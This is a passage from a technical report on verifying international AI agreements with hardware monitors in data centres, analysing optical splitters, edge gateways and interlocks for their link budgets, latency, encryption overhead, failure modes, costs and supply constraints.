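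Some Chinese experts also want evidence that doesn't depend on a developer's word. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, written for Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Dong says that AI systems can produce tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did. Cryptography can then prove to outsiders what happened without revealing weights or data. Hash commitments rest on similar reasoning, but the proposal leaves open whose hardware should make the record.

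*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) is a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers on how the two countries could cooperate. They turn broad goals into specific claims that can be checked, and describe ways to check them through oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They also consider how the two countries could develop verification tools through research that both trust. For a traffic monitor, such research could let engineers from each side try to break the device before either government had to rely on it. Shih and colleagues caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research, testing and work with public authorities and industry.

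## Effects on speed and reliability

Engineers from rival states could trust a monitor and still reject it because it slows the cluster or makes its links fail. Petrie and Aarne want added hardware to have little effect on delay, throughput and reliability. They roughly guess that developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1% to 2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy regulations, and 20% with high-level support. A splitter takes some of the light from the link it copies, while an inline device adds delay and can stop the traffic when it breaks.

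### How much light a link can spare

Engineers measure the loss of light in decibels (dB):

loss = 10 × log₁₀(power in ÷ power out).

A loss of 3 dB leaves about half the light, and a loss of 10 dB leaves a tenth. Losses along a link add up, so a fibre that loses 1.5 dB and a connector that loses 0.7 dB together lose 2.2 dB. The link budget is the largest total loss at which the link should still work.

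400G-DR4, a common type of 400 Gb/s link that runs over single-mode fibre for up to 500 metres, has a loss budget of 3.0 dB. *Considerations and discussion around an optimized link budget for 400GBASE-DR4* (Nicholl, Mazzini and Traverso, 2015) shows this figure in an early draft of the standard, and Cisco's *400G QSFP Transceiver Modules Data Sheet* (2026) lists the same limit for a current product.

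nacicankaya assumes that each connector loses 0.35 dB and the fibre 0.4 dB per kilometre. A 90/10 splitter costs the live link 0.46 dB for the light it diverts, up to 0.2 dB for imperfections, and 0.1 dB for the two splices that join it to the fibre, or 0.76 dB in total. On a 500-metre link with four connectors, this leaves

3.0 − (4 × 0.35) − (0.5 × 0.4) − 0.76 = 0.64 dB.

The splitter uses more than half of the link's 1.4 dB margin. nacicankaya treats a margin of at least 1.5 dB as feasible, 0.5 to 1.5 dB as marginal, and less than 0.5 dB as infeasible, so this link only just passes.

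The result also depends on good connectors. Bernstein, in *Optimizing New Short-Reach Singlemode Deployments with Verified Ultra-Low Loss (ULL) Components*, puts connectors that lose 0.35 dB in the best of three classes. Four standard connectors at 0.6 dB each would leave only 0.4 dB for a splitter. Bernstein advises designers to use guaranteed maximum losses instead of typical ones, because dirt, misalignment and ageing lasers also use up the margin. Siemon, the cabling company that publishes this advice, has an interest in selling better connectors. If the connectors reflect too much light, the DR4 budget falls to 2.7 dB, which would reduce the 0.64 dB margin to 0.34 dB.

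The table shows the remaining margin for several arrangements, using nacicankaya's loss figures. The multimode link is 50 metres long, the maximum for Cisco's 400 Gb/s multimode module, and has a budget of 1.9 dB. Multimode fibre loses about 3 dB per kilometre. A link with two connectors runs directly between machines, and a link with four connectors passes through two patch panels.

| Link | No splitter | 95/5 splitter | 90/10 splitter |
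|---|---|---|---|
| Single-mode, four connectors | 1.40 dB | 0.88 dB | 0.64 dB |
| Single-mode, two connectors | 2.10 dB | 1.58 dB | 1.34 dB |
| Multimode, four connectors | 0.35 dB | −0.17 dB | −0.41 dB |
| Multimode, two connectors | 1.05 dB | 0.53 dB | 0.29 dB |

Installers would have to fusion-splice the splitter into the fibre, because using two more connectors instead would add 0.6 dB of loss and use up almost all of the margin on the first link.

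Changing the optics could help more. Cisco's 400G-FR4 module also uses single-mode fibre but tolerates 4 dB of loss, so under the same assumptions a 90/10 splitter would leave 1.64 dB. FR4 also sends four colours of light through one fibre in each direction, whereas DR4 uses four fibres in each direction, so copying both directions would take two splitters instead of eight.

Google's two-way links between TPUs have little light to spare, partly because of its optical switches. *Mission Apollo* (Urata, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes these switches, which Google had by then used in its data centres for nearly a decade. They steer light from one fibre to another with tiny mirrors and lose up to 2 dB, or 37% of the light. The paper calls the link budget, which is the loss a link can tolerate, "a very precious commodity". Sending light both ways through one fibre also makes reflections more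 harmful. In an ordinary link, reflected light returns to the transmitter, but in Google's it reaches the receiver at the same end and interferes with the incoming signal. A splitter would take light from this link and could add reflections.

### Reading the faint copy

The monitor's receiver gets a weaker signal than the one on the live link. Engineers measure optical power in dBm (decibels relative to one milliwatt), so 0 dBm is 1 milliwatt and −10 dBm is 0.1 milliwatts. nacicankaya takes 0 to 3 dBm as the typical power a DR4 transmitter puts into each fibre. A 10% copy would then arrive at about −10 to −7 dBm. Cisco's ordinary DR4 receiver needs an average power of at least −5.9 dBm, so it couldn't read the copy reliably.

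A dedicated receiver might be able to read the copy. nacicankaya cites a laboratory device that works down to −9.7 dBm at this speed. The copy would be 0.3 dB too faint for that device with the weakest typical transmitter, and 2.7 dB above its limit with the strongest. A 95/5 splitter takes less light from the live link, but its copy arrives at only −13 to −10 dBm. Reading that copy would take an optical amplifier or a more sensitive detector, such as the avalanche photodiodes in some long-distance modules, which work down to about −12 dBm.

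The next generation of links doubles the signalling rate, which makes faint light harder to read. The best laboratory receiver that nacicankaya found for these links needs at least −4.8 dBm, so a copy carrying 10% of the light would be roughly 2 to 5 dB too weak. nacicankaya therefore expects monitors on these links to need amplifiers.

Errors in the monitor's copy of the traffic don't disturb the cluster, but they can make the evidence unreliable. Ethernet links send extra data that lets a receiver correct a limited number of wrong bits. If the monitor receives more errors than it can correct, its hash will differ from the operator's even if the operator has done nothing wrong.

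### Weak links in a large fleet

A link budget describes one link that meets its specification, but real clusters contain many thousands of links, and some are already close to failing. *Production Monitoring of Optics in Meta Datacenters* (John, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta tracks its optical modules from testing through years of service. nacicankaya cites the paper's data on the lowest power that modules of one type received during a day. The "P1" value, presumably the level that 99% of modules exceeded, was −3.42 dBm, but the tail of the distribution extended below −8 dBm.

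These observations from a deployed fleet show how much margins vary between modules. A module at −3.42 dBm would be about 2.5 dB above Cisco's minimum for DR4, while one at −8 dBm would be 2 dB below it. The comparison is approximate because nacicankaya doesn't name the type of optics Meta measured, and limits differ by type.

A 90/10 splitter on every link would shift the whole distribution down by about 0.76 dB. Most links would keep working, but those already near their limit would start to fail. nacicankaya infers that even a 0.5 dB loss would measurably raise the failure rate, especially as lasers weaken with age, and so prefers 95/5 splitters where the monitor can work with the fainter copy. Nobody has published a test with splitters installed across a fleet. If, for example, one link in 1,000 were within 0.76 dB of its limit, adding splitters to 100,000 links would make 100 of them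 faulty. The operator could find most of these during installation and clean or replace them, but other links would drift too close to their limit later.

When a weak link drops, it often recovers by itself, sometimes within milliseconds. Engineers call this a flap. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) uses a projection in which an optical module fails completely once in millions of hours but flaps once in hundreds of thousands of hours. If each of 100,000 links flapped every 300,000 hours, the cluster would have a flap every three hours on average. The paper does not independently validate the projection.

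Changes in optical power can cause flaps. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026) gives the example of dust drifting through the light path inside a module. A splitter would make such disturbances more likely to cause flaps, because it leaves the link with less light to spare.

Flaps matter so much in AI clusters because accelerators in a training run wait for one another. According to the trade publication Converge Digest, Meta's Drew Alduino considers link interruptions a more relevant measure than component failures. Meta has proposed an "annual interruption rate", and nacicankaya would judge taps by it. In Data Center Frontier's *AI Clusters and the New Economics of Data Center Optics*, Cisco's Bill Gartner says that large customers have reported losing as much as 40% of their GPU efficiency to flaps. Cisco sells optics, and this is presumably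 an extreme case, but operators clearly take the problem seriously. Converge Digest also reports that Google's Ryohei Urata warned against accepting a higher failure rate even for a 10% power saving, since the failures could leave a thousand TPUs idle. He would probably be just as reluctant to accept a higher failure rate in order to add a monitor.

### Delay inside the cluster

A splitter adds almost no delay, because light travels through it at nearly the same speed as through the rest of the fibre. A retimer adds about 60 nanoseconds, according to nacicankaya, and probably more on the newest copper links, because their signals need more processing.

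Light takes about 5 nanoseconds to travel a metre in fibre, so 60 nanoseconds is the delay from 12 metres of extra cable. Urata and colleagues write that an ordinary network switch adds tens or hundreds of nanoseconds. But they wanted the optical modules for Google's machine-learning systems to add less than 100 nanoseconds, and one retimer would use more than half of that.

The effect on training depends on how often the accelerators have to wait for a message. In a "ring all-reduce", a standard way to combine gradients, each of N servers sends data only to its neighbour in a ring. Every server divides its gradients into N pieces. In the first N − 1 steps, the pieces travel around the ring and each server adds its own numbers to the piece it receives. In another N − 1 steps, the finished sums travel around so that every server has all of them. The total time is

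2(N − 1) × (a + S ÷ (N × B)),

where a is the fixed delay per step, S is the size of the gradients and B is the speed of each link.

With 1,024 servers, the operation takes 2,046 steps. The results in the next table are calculated, not measured, and assume 50 GB/s (400 Gb/s) links and a fixed delay of 2 microseconds before any monitor is added.

| Data to combine | Time without retimers | Time added by 60 ns per step | Increase |
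|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB | 44 ms | 0.12 ms | 0.3% |
| 1 MB | 4.1 ms | 0.12 ms | 3% |

The retimers add the same amount of time in both cases, but this added time matters more for the small transfer. There, each server sends pieces of about 1 KB, so fixed delays account for nearly all the transfer time. Sending a 1 KB piece takes only 20 nanoseconds, a third of the retimer's delay.

A 10-millisecond buffer at every step would be disastrous. It would add

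2,046 × 10 ms ≈ 20 seconds

to an operation that normally takes 44 milliseconds. Meta's largest Llama 3 run completed a full training step in about 6 seconds, so one such operation per step would more than quadruple the length of the run.

Real clusters also use other algorithms. In a tree, for example, pairs of servers combine their gradients, then pairs of pairs, and so on. With 1,024 servers, the sums take about ten steps to reach the top and ten to come back down. Retimers would add only about 1.2 microseconds, but 10-millisecond buffers would add 0.2 seconds, still several times as long as the whole ring operation. Other systems first combine gradients within each rack, or have the switches do the additions. Training software can also hide some of the delay by sending the gradients for one layer while the accelerators compute those for the next.

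### Delay at the edge

The same 10-millisecond buffer adds little delay where traffic leaves the building. At the 30 milliseconds per token that Cankaya and colleagues assume, a 500-token answer takes 15 seconds. A gateway that holds the prompt for 10 milliseconds and each packet of the answer for 10 milliseconds adds 20 milliseconds in total, or about 0.13%. The delay doesn't grow with the number of tokens, because the model generates the next token while the gateway is holding the previous one.

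This is no longer true if the work has to wait for a reply from outside. An AI agent that calls 1,000 outside services, one after another, would lose 20 seconds. That delay may be acceptable for a task that takes an hour, but not for one that takes a minute.

The buffer also needs far less memory at the edge. For a 256-GPU unit, 10 milliseconds of outgoing chatbot traffic fills about 1 MB. Holding 10 milliseconds of everything the unit can exchange with its neighbours would take 256 GB of very fast memory.

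### The measured cost of encryption

An interlock that encrypts traffic adds work as well as delay. Petrie and Aarne estimated this work, for NVLink, at about 3% of an H100's computing power. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) provides better evidence. It compares the same work with and without Nvidia's confidential computing mode on a server with eight B200 GPUs. This mode encrypts the data on the PCIe bus, the CPU's commands to the GPUs, and the traffic on NVLink. It is a trusted execution environment, not an interlock, but an interlock close to the accelerator would have to encrypt much of the same traffic.

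| Work | Loss of performance |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, tuned software | under 1% |
| Inference on four GPUs, tuned software | about 1.5% |
| Inference on eight GPUs, tuned software | about 3% |
| Inference on one GPU, a standard program as shipped | about 35% to 39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10% to 13% |

The large loss with untuned software comes mainly from the CPU's many small exchanges with the GPU. Starting a kernel took 3.5 microseconds without encryption and 15.7 with it. Asad and Grunseid wrote a test program that imitates a chatbot generating tokens, in which the CPU starts about 181 kernels at each step. Encryption made each step take 2.4 times as long. When they recorded the whole step as one "graph", which the CPU can start with a single command, encryption added only 4% to the step's time.

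Tuning helps training much less, because the slowdown in training comes from the encrypted traffic between GPUs. An operator would need 11% to 15% more GPUs to finish a training run in the same time. That is well above the 5% that Petrie and Aarne thought regulation could justify, though below the 20% they would accept with high-level support.

Encryption also limits the PCIe bus to about 10 GB/s for each GPU, roughly a sixth of what the bus can carry in one direction. One CPU core does all the encryption for each GPU, and adding more software threads doesn't help. Models load more slowly as a result, but this hardly affects a server that keeps the same model in memory for days. The calculations inside the GPU run at full speed and use no more energy.

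The experiment covered only one server, so it didn't measure the overhead of encrypting the links between servers. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which may want the overhead to look small, although they note that Nvidia reports a similar result for inference. One of their early runs showed an apparent 16% loss when the real loss was 2%, because the GPU had not recovered properly from the previous test. An operator and a verifier who disagreed about a monitor's burden could easily produce conflicting measurements in the same way, so they should agree on a procedure before testing.

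### What happens when the device breaks

Designers of an inline device have to decide what happens to traffic when the device fails. If it fails open, traffic continues unchecked, so users keep their service but the verifier loses control. If it fails closed, traffic stops, so the verifier keeps control but users lose their service.

A monitor behind a splitter always fails open, so the verifier loses only the record when it fails. An inline device has to regenerate the signal, so it fails closed without power. To make it fail open, designers can add an optical switch that joins the incoming and outgoing fibres when the power goes off.

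That switch lets an operator bypass the gateway by breaking it. A fast link could then transmit a whole model in seconds, long before an inspector could arrive. A gateway that protects model weights therefore has to fail closed.

A cap on training can tolerate a short gateway failure. In the earlier example, the cluster of 100,000 H100s performs about 1.5 × 10²³ operations in an hour, or 0.15% of a 10²⁶ cap. The gateway could fail open for that hour, as long as the verifier learned of the failure immediately and counted repeated failures against the operator. A splitter on the bypass fibre would also keep a record of the traffic while the gateway was down.

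Failing closed can be expensive. nacicankaya estimates that a 256-GPU unit produces 50 billion tokens per day, which brings in $100,000 at $2 per million tokens, or about $4,200 per hour. This may be too high, because nacicankaya's estimate of 385,000 tokens per second gives only 33 billion tokens per day, worth about $67,000. Both figures assume that the unit is always busy and that no other unit can take over its users.

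For a site with 200,000 GPUs, the higher estimate comes to about $78 million per day, or $54,000 per minute. One gateway for the whole site would put all of this at risk. If each unit had its own gateway, a single failure would stop only one of the site's roughly 780 units, and other units might have room for its users.

### Spare devices

A second gateway reduces the risk further. A single gateway that works 99.9% of the time would be out of service for 8.8 hours per year, which would cost a 256-GPU unit $36,500 at the higher estimate. If two such gateways failed independently and either could carry all the traffic, both would be down at the same time for about 32 seconds per year.

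Failures are often not independent, though, because both gateways might have the same software fault, share a power supply or receive the same bad update. The spare also needs an up-to-date copy of the first gateway's connection tables. Without it, users would lose their connections when the spare takes over, although they could reconnect. The spare is another route out of the building, so the verifier has to protect it as carefully as the first gateway.

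nacicankaya expects reliability to be manageable at the edge, because operators already run networks that are much more complicated than a gateway. Inside the cluster there are far more devices to fail. Meta's Llama 3 run already had an interruption about every three hours. If every GPU in such a run had an interlock that failed closed once in a million hours, the interlocks would cause about 21 more interruptions over the whole run, an increase of 5%. If they failed as often as the rest of the system did per GPU, the number would double.

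Petrie and Aarne suggest either allowing regular maintenance or arranging the hardware to tolerate partial failures. Their two-processor scheme for rival blocs would instead make the system less tolerant of failures, because faults would stop work about twice as often as with one processor.

### False alarms

Even a very low rate of false alarms matters when thousands of inline devices make checks all day. Suppose a cluster has 100,000 interlocks and each makes one check per minute, for 144 million checks per day. If one check in a billion wrongly blocks permitted work, the cluster has a false stop about once a week, but at one in a million this happens about every ten minutes.

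One false stop per week would hardly matter in a training run that already fails every few hours, because the software would load the last checkpoint and continue. If false stops happened every ten minutes, the run might never reach its next checkpoint.

The device could confirm a decision to block data before acting on it, for instance by having another processor repeat the check. This would remove random errors, but not those caused by a badly written rule, which both processors would apply in the same way. It would also delay the data further, and in a ring all-reduce the other servers would soon be waiting too.

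False alarms do the most harm when an enclosure permanently disables the accelerator on detecting tampering. If each enclosure had a one in 10,000 chance per year of mistaking, say, a jolt during maintenance for an attack, a site with 100,000 accelerators would lose about ten a year. Enclosures that only reveal tampering would instead cause about ten unnecessary inspections a year.

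## Cost, supply and time to deploy

Published cost estimates for monitors cover materials only. They leave out installation, staff, spare parts, the physical security that keeps an operator from routing a cable around the monitor, and running costs such as unnecessary inspections and lost accelerators. The most detailed estimates come from nacicankaya and cover passive taps and an edge gateway. They are design estimates from early 2026, and nobody has yet checked them against the bills for a finished project.

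### Parts for one site

The example site is xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which uses the same 256-GPU units as nacicankaya's calculations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the site, with 200,000 GPUs, cost about $9.3 billion, including utilities and land. That is about $46,500 per GPU, or $12 million per unit.

For the edge gateway, nacicankaya allows for 60 Tb/s, or 100 times the chatbot traffic expected at a site this size. That would fill 150 links of 400 Gb/s. Each link needs an FPGA and two transceivers, the plug-in modules that convert between light and electrical signals. One transceiver takes the traffic in and the other sends it out again. The parts cost

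(300 × $450) + (150 × $5,000) = $885,000,

or about 0.01% of the cost of the site.

One FPGA can keep up with a 400 Gb/s link because hashing divides easily into parallel streams. A single hashing circuit processes about 34 Gb/s, so 12 are enough. Together with the circuits that find packet boundaries, they fill less than a quarter of a mid-range FPGA. The logic for rewriting headers, which this estimate doesn't cover, would have to fit in the rest of the chip. Buffering all 60 Tb/s of traffic for 10 milliseconds would take 75 GB of memory, a small expense. The total cost would be about $3.5 million even if the operator and the verifier each wanted their own processors and the site kept a spare of everything.

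The sampling taps between units cost more because there are so many units. Splitters are cheap, but each unit also needs an optical switch that can select one of its 256 fibres. nacicankaya estimates that this switch would cost $10,000 to $15,000, extrapolating from a 64-fibre model that sells for about $5,000. A $5,000 FPGA, a sensitive receiver or amplifier, and the splices bring the total to about $25,000 per unit, or 0.2% of the unit's cost. Parts for all of the site's roughly 780 units would cost $20 million.

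nacicankaya puts the cost of the storage taps at 0.3% to 0.5% of the site's cost in one passage and 0.6% to 0.75% in another. The higher range is said to apply to networks that already have suitable optics, but the listed parts don't add up that way.

| Parts per 256-GPU unit | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Three to six FPGAs | $15,000 | $30,000 |
| Optical receivers | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| Total with existing optics | $35,000 (0.3%) | $60,000 (0.5%) |
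| Replacement transceivers | $37,000 | $37,000 |
| Total with replaced optics | $72,000 (0.6%) | $97,000 (0.8%) |

The lower range therefore applies where the storage network already has single-mode links, and the higher one where the operator has to install them. The lower range may be slightly too low. The taps have to process about 3 Tb/s per unit, so each FPGA would handle 500 Gb/s to 1 Tb/s, compared with 400 Gb/s at the edge. At 400 Gb/s each, a unit would need eight FPGAs, and the taps would cost 0.5% to 0.6% without any new optics.

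Replacing optics is also expensive inside the units, where many links use multimode fibre. New transceivers for 256 links would cost about $150,000 at the same price, raising the cost of sampling taps there to about 1.5% of the unit's cost. An operator that orders suitable optics when building the data centre would pay only about 0.1% extra, according to nacicankaya. A government that expects to want taps later could therefore save a lot of money by asking for single-mode fibre now.

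### Storing the originals

A hash is useful only if the operator keeps the data behind it. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage for 100,000 GPUs that produce 200 million tokens per second, with each token in a 200-byte wrapper:

2 × 10⁸ × 200 bytes × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.26 × 10¹⁸ bytes per year.

This is 1,260 petabytes (PB), or 1.26 million terabytes. In early 2026 a 28 TB hard drive cost about €500, so the operator would need 45,000 drives costing about €22.5 million in total. Colossus 1 has twice as many GPUs and would need €45 million of drives, which is more than the gateway and the sampling taps cost together. The estimate covers only the drives, not the servers, electricity or a second copy of the data. A careful operator would probably want a second copy, since missing data count as a failed challenge.

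Most of these bytes are the same wrapper repeated for every token. If the operator stored four bytes per token and rebuilt the wrapper when challenged, the data from the 100,000 GPUs would take up only 25 PB, or €450,000 worth of drives. The rebuilt data would have to match the original exactly, because one wrong character changes the hash. Either way, the verifier could store one hash for every 100 packets, which would take up 2 PB per year and fit on 72 drives, compared with 200 PB per year for one hash per packet.

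The $885,000 gateway can handle 100 times the expected traffic, but the €45 million storage estimate covers only the expected amount. If the site sent out 60 Tb/s, the gateway would cost the same, but a year of records would fill 8.4 million drives. The drives would cost €4.2 billion, roughly half as much as the data centre.

An operator in that position could keep the data for a shorter time. Cankaya mentions a US government memorandum that, until May 2026, required civilian agencies at the highest logging level to keep full recordings of network traffic for 72 hours. Storing three days of traffic at 60 Tb/s would require about €35 million of drives. But the verifier would have to make its challenges within three days, and couldn't re-examine old records with better software.

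The operator could also regenerate traffic instead of storing it. Ordinary networking software divides the same data into packets differently each time, which changes the hashes. Cankaya reports that researchers have demonstrated custom software that produces identical packets on every run, across several machines. That work was still unpublished in mid-2026.

### The total, and what it leaves out

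| Item for 200,000 GPUs | Estimated cost of materials | Share of $9.3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Edge gateway | $0.9 million | 0.01% |
| Sampling taps between units | $20 million | 0.2% |
| Storage taps, existing optics | $27–47 million | 0.3–0.5% |
| Storage taps, replaced optics | $57–76 million | 0.6–0.8% |
| Operator's drives for one year of expected traffic | €45 million | about 0.5% |

Counting a euro as a dollar, the whole system would add 1.0% to 1.2% to the cost of the site if the existing optics are kept, and 1.3% to 1.5% if they are replaced. nacicankaya wants taps to cost less than 5%, and ideally less than 1%. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept up to 10%, but ideally less than 1%. The total is within the 1% to 2% that Petrie and Aarne guess developers would tolerate without regulation.

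Staff could easily cost more than the gateway. Keeping one guard at one door around the clock takes about five full-time employees. At an illustrative $150,000 each, they would cost $750,000 a year, nearly as much as all the gateway's parts. The estimates also leave out the facility that replays the challenged work and the inspectors who check the cables.

### What an interlock could cost

For the interlock, Petrie and Aarne provide a development plan and cost limits instead of a list of parts. At Colossus 1's $46,500 per GPU, their limits work out as follows:

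| Circumstances | Acceptable increase in cost | Budget per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1–2% | $465–930 |
| Needed to satisfy regulations | 5% | $2,325 |
| High-level support | 20% | $9,300 |

The budget has to cover the interlock, the guarantee processor and a share of the secure enclosure, and it may also have to cover lost performance. Training with Nvidia's encryption needs at least 11% more GPUs, which would cost about $1 billion for a site like Colossus 1, not including the interlocks. Other designs may slow training less, but monitoring could still be expensive even if the interlock itself is cheap.

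Developing the system would be cheap by comparison. Petrie and Aarne think an outside group could produce a working version for $10 million to $100 million, using a network card as the interlock. They divide the work into four projects:

| Project | Estimated effort |
|---|---|
| Enclosure that shows tampering | 2–10 person-years |
| Guarantee processor | 12–44 person-years |
| Accurate record of the computation | about 24 person-years |
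| Automatic checking of the rules | at least 14 person-years |

Together these come to at least 52 to 92 person-years, not counting the work of integrating the parts. The edge gateway is much simpler. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months, and that the engineers' time would cost more than the materials. The smallest useful version would connect one server running a model, one gateway and one server for checking the results.

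### Who has to cooperate, and how long it takes

Anyone with access to the building can install a gateway or a splitter, so deploying these devices mainly requires the operator's consent. Installing monitors closer to the accelerator requires help from the hardware's manufacturers.

| Monitor | Whose cooperation it needs | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Edge gateway | The operator's | First step of a rollout |
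| Storage taps | The operator's | Months if urgent, otherwise about a year |
| Sampling taps between units | The operator's | Several years for worldwide use |
| Taps on copper links | The switch or retimer maker's | At least a year before production begins |
| Interlock on a network card | The operator's or accelerator designer's | 2 to 4 years if integration is easy |
| Interlock inside the accelerator | The accelerator manufacturer's | 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips |

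The first four estimates are nacicankaya's, and the last two are Petrie and Aarne's. The estimates measure slightly different things. The 3.7 to 7.9 years, for instance, include the time for most of the world's computing power to move to the new chips. Petrie and Aarne allow 1 to 4 years for manufacturers to change all leading designs, then add 2.7 to 3.9 years, based on Epoch AI's data on Nvidia chips, for the previous generation to stop being useful for frontier development.

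If manufacturers started in December 2026, chips with interlocks would come to dominate the world's stock of AI chips between the middle of 2030 and late 2034. This forecast assumes that the stock keeps growing as fast as it has recently. If growth slowed, older chips would make up a significant share for longer. Ansari cites a similar estimate for metering built into chips, of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for rollout. By then, other countries may be able to make advanced chips too. Ansari warns that controls built into hardware depend on a few companies dominating production, and that their dominance may last only about as long as development would take.

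A replacement network card avoids the wait for new accelerators, and an outside group could design one. But whoever manages the cards in a large data centre, usually the operator or the accelerator's designer, would have to agree to install it. Petrie and Aarne expect less resistance to replacing the management controller, because the cluster's speed doesn't depend on it. However, the controller would be a much weaker monitor.

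New firmware could reach existing machines faster than new hardware, but devices with secure boot accept only firmware that their manufacturer has signed. An accelerator board contains parts from several companies, so the signature might not need to come from the company that designed the main chip.

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027. Companies planned to build many data centres between 2025 and 2030, and might still be developing AI in them years later. A project that began in December 2026 and took two to four years would miss this target, even with a replacement card. Many of these data centres will therefore open without interlocks, and a government that wants to monitor them will have to retrofit them.

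### Faster links

An inline device has to forward every bit at the speed of the link, so it needs upgrading as links get faster. An interlock designed for the H100's NVLink connection would limit a Rubin GPU's NVLink traffic to less than a third of its full speed. Petrie and Aarne therefore expect interlocks to need upgrading more often than passive devices that only take measurements. For a network card, they want encryption circuits that handle 800 or 1,600 Gb/s, or at least a design that engineers could scale up to those speeds. The interlock's designers would have to work alongside the accelerator's designers to have an interlock ready when each new generation ships.

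A splitter is a piece of glass, so it can stay in place when links get faster, provided the new links use the same type of fibre and a similar wavelength. The receiver has to change because it must read the faster signal, but a sampling monitor doesn't have to process more data. If it keeps recording 20 Gb/s while a unit's links double in speed, the share of traffic it records falls from 0.01% to 0.005%, which is still plenty to find a training run that lasts for weeks.

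The edge gateway is inline, but it is easier to keep up to date than an interlock because its traffic is light enough to divide among several devices. The operator can add more devices as traffic grows.

### Enough parts for the whole world

A global agreement would need far more parts than a single site. nacicankaya bases the totals on Epoch AI's estimate that the world has computing power equal to about 15 million H100s, or 58,600 units of 256 GPUs. But the published totals include 390,600 optical switches, and each unit needs only one, so they match Epoch AI's 2027 projection of 100 million H100s. The table gives corrected figures for both stock sizes.

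| Part | 15 million H100 equivalents | 100 million H100 equivalents | Supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical switches | 58,600 | 390,600 | About 10,000 in 2023; forecast of over 50,000 a year by 2029 |
| Replacement transceivers | 37.5 million | 250 million | Forecast of about 71 million fast modules in 2026 |
| FPGAs | 0.2–0.4 million | 1.6–2.7 million | Uncertain, probably low millions a year |
| Splitters | 19 million | 125 million | About 200 million for China Mobile alone in 2025–27 |

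These are the parts for storage taps and one level of sampling taps. The transceiver figures assume that every operator has to replace its optics, which is too pessimistic, since many links already use single-mode fibre. The totals are probably also too high because a new chip may count as several H100s, but its network links haven't become faster in proportion, so it needs fewer taps than those H100s would.

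The supply of optical switches is the tightest constraint. At world production of 50,000 per year, equipping the smaller stock would take 14 months and the larger one nearly eight years, even if no other buyers received any. Fully replacing the optics for the larger stock would take three and a half times as many fast transceivers as are forecast for 2026. nacicankaya reports that suppliers of both switches and transceivers were already struggling to meet demand.

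Production of optical switches could expand, however. nacicankaya thinks low demand has limited it more than manufacturing difficulty has, and the market researcher Cignal AI raised its forecast for 2029 sales by about 40% during 2025. A sampling tap may also work with a simpler switch than those in Google's data centres, which connect many inputs to many outputs. The tap only has to connect one of 256 fibres to a single output.

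Gateways would put little strain on supply. Covering 100 million H100 equivalents would take 75,000 FPGAs and 150,000 transceivers, at a cost of about $440 million, even with the allowance for 100 times the expected traffic. nacicankaya therefore suggests starting at the edge, adding storage taps within a year, and installing sampling taps over several years as production grows. During those years, the verifier would have the least evidence about large training runs, because their gradients never cross the edge or the storage network.

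### Precedents in finance and defence

Several industries already record traffic at high speed. Deutsche Börse used 60 devices from the network equipment maker Arista to copy, timestamp and store the traffic on its trading network in Frankfurt, according to Cankaya. EU financial rules require such records, and courts may have to rely on them. About 100 US telecommunications service providers use a passive device from Subsentio to carry out legally authorised wiretaps.

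The products on sale can record links of 10 to 400 Gb/s. One has 60 TB of built-in storage, which a fully used 100 Gb/s link would fill in 80 minutes. That is enough for a stock exchange, which can keep short recordings, but an AI data centre would have to store hashes or move the original data elsewhere.

Military networks provide a precedent for inline devices. Cankaya and colleagues cite the German company Infodas, which makes a security gateway and an FPGA network card that is approved for classified information. Cankaya adds that air-defence networks use FPGAs with similarly protected supply chains.

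From precedents like these, nacicankaya concludes that parties who distrust each other already operate traffic recorders successfully. The stock exchange example only partly supports this. Traders have reasons to hide what they do, but the exchange owns the network and the recorders, and the traders don't run the building. In an AI agreement, the party under suspicion would house and power the monitor. Amazon's Nitro cards are a limited precedent for the same reason.

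### Prototypes

By mid-2026, researchers had built or tested several pieces of a monitoring system for AI data centres:

- Bandwidth limits. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype raised alarms on a cluster of two servers, and Amodo built a limiter for individual server trays.
- Power measurement. Petrie and Aarne describe a flexHEG prototype that takes detailed readings of power consumption. It is not on the data path, so it is not an interlock.
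- Memory tests. Amodo ran early experiments on filling a machine's memory with random data, to show that nothing else is stored there.
- Rewriting gateway. The Secure Gateway Device existed as a slow software simulation. NetWarden ran on real hardware, but on a reprogrammable switch, and Cankaya wrote that nobody had yet built such a device with its logic fixed in an FPGA.
- Optical taps. Amodo was investigating whether splitters work at the speeds of current and upcoming AI links under realistic conditions. Cankaya expects the answer to decide whether taps inside the data centre can be quick and affordable to install, or whether verifiers should concentrate on the edge.

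Cankaya lists some basic problems that remain: how to install the taps securely, how to power them, and how a device could raise an alarm that a hostile state can't suppress.

nacicankaya proposes a small pilot with off-the-shelf parts, on machines that only run finished models. It would also be a chance to measure what crosses the edge of a working AI data centre. nacicankaya had no data on the real mix of traffic there, and the mix determines whether a year of records costs millions of euros or billions.
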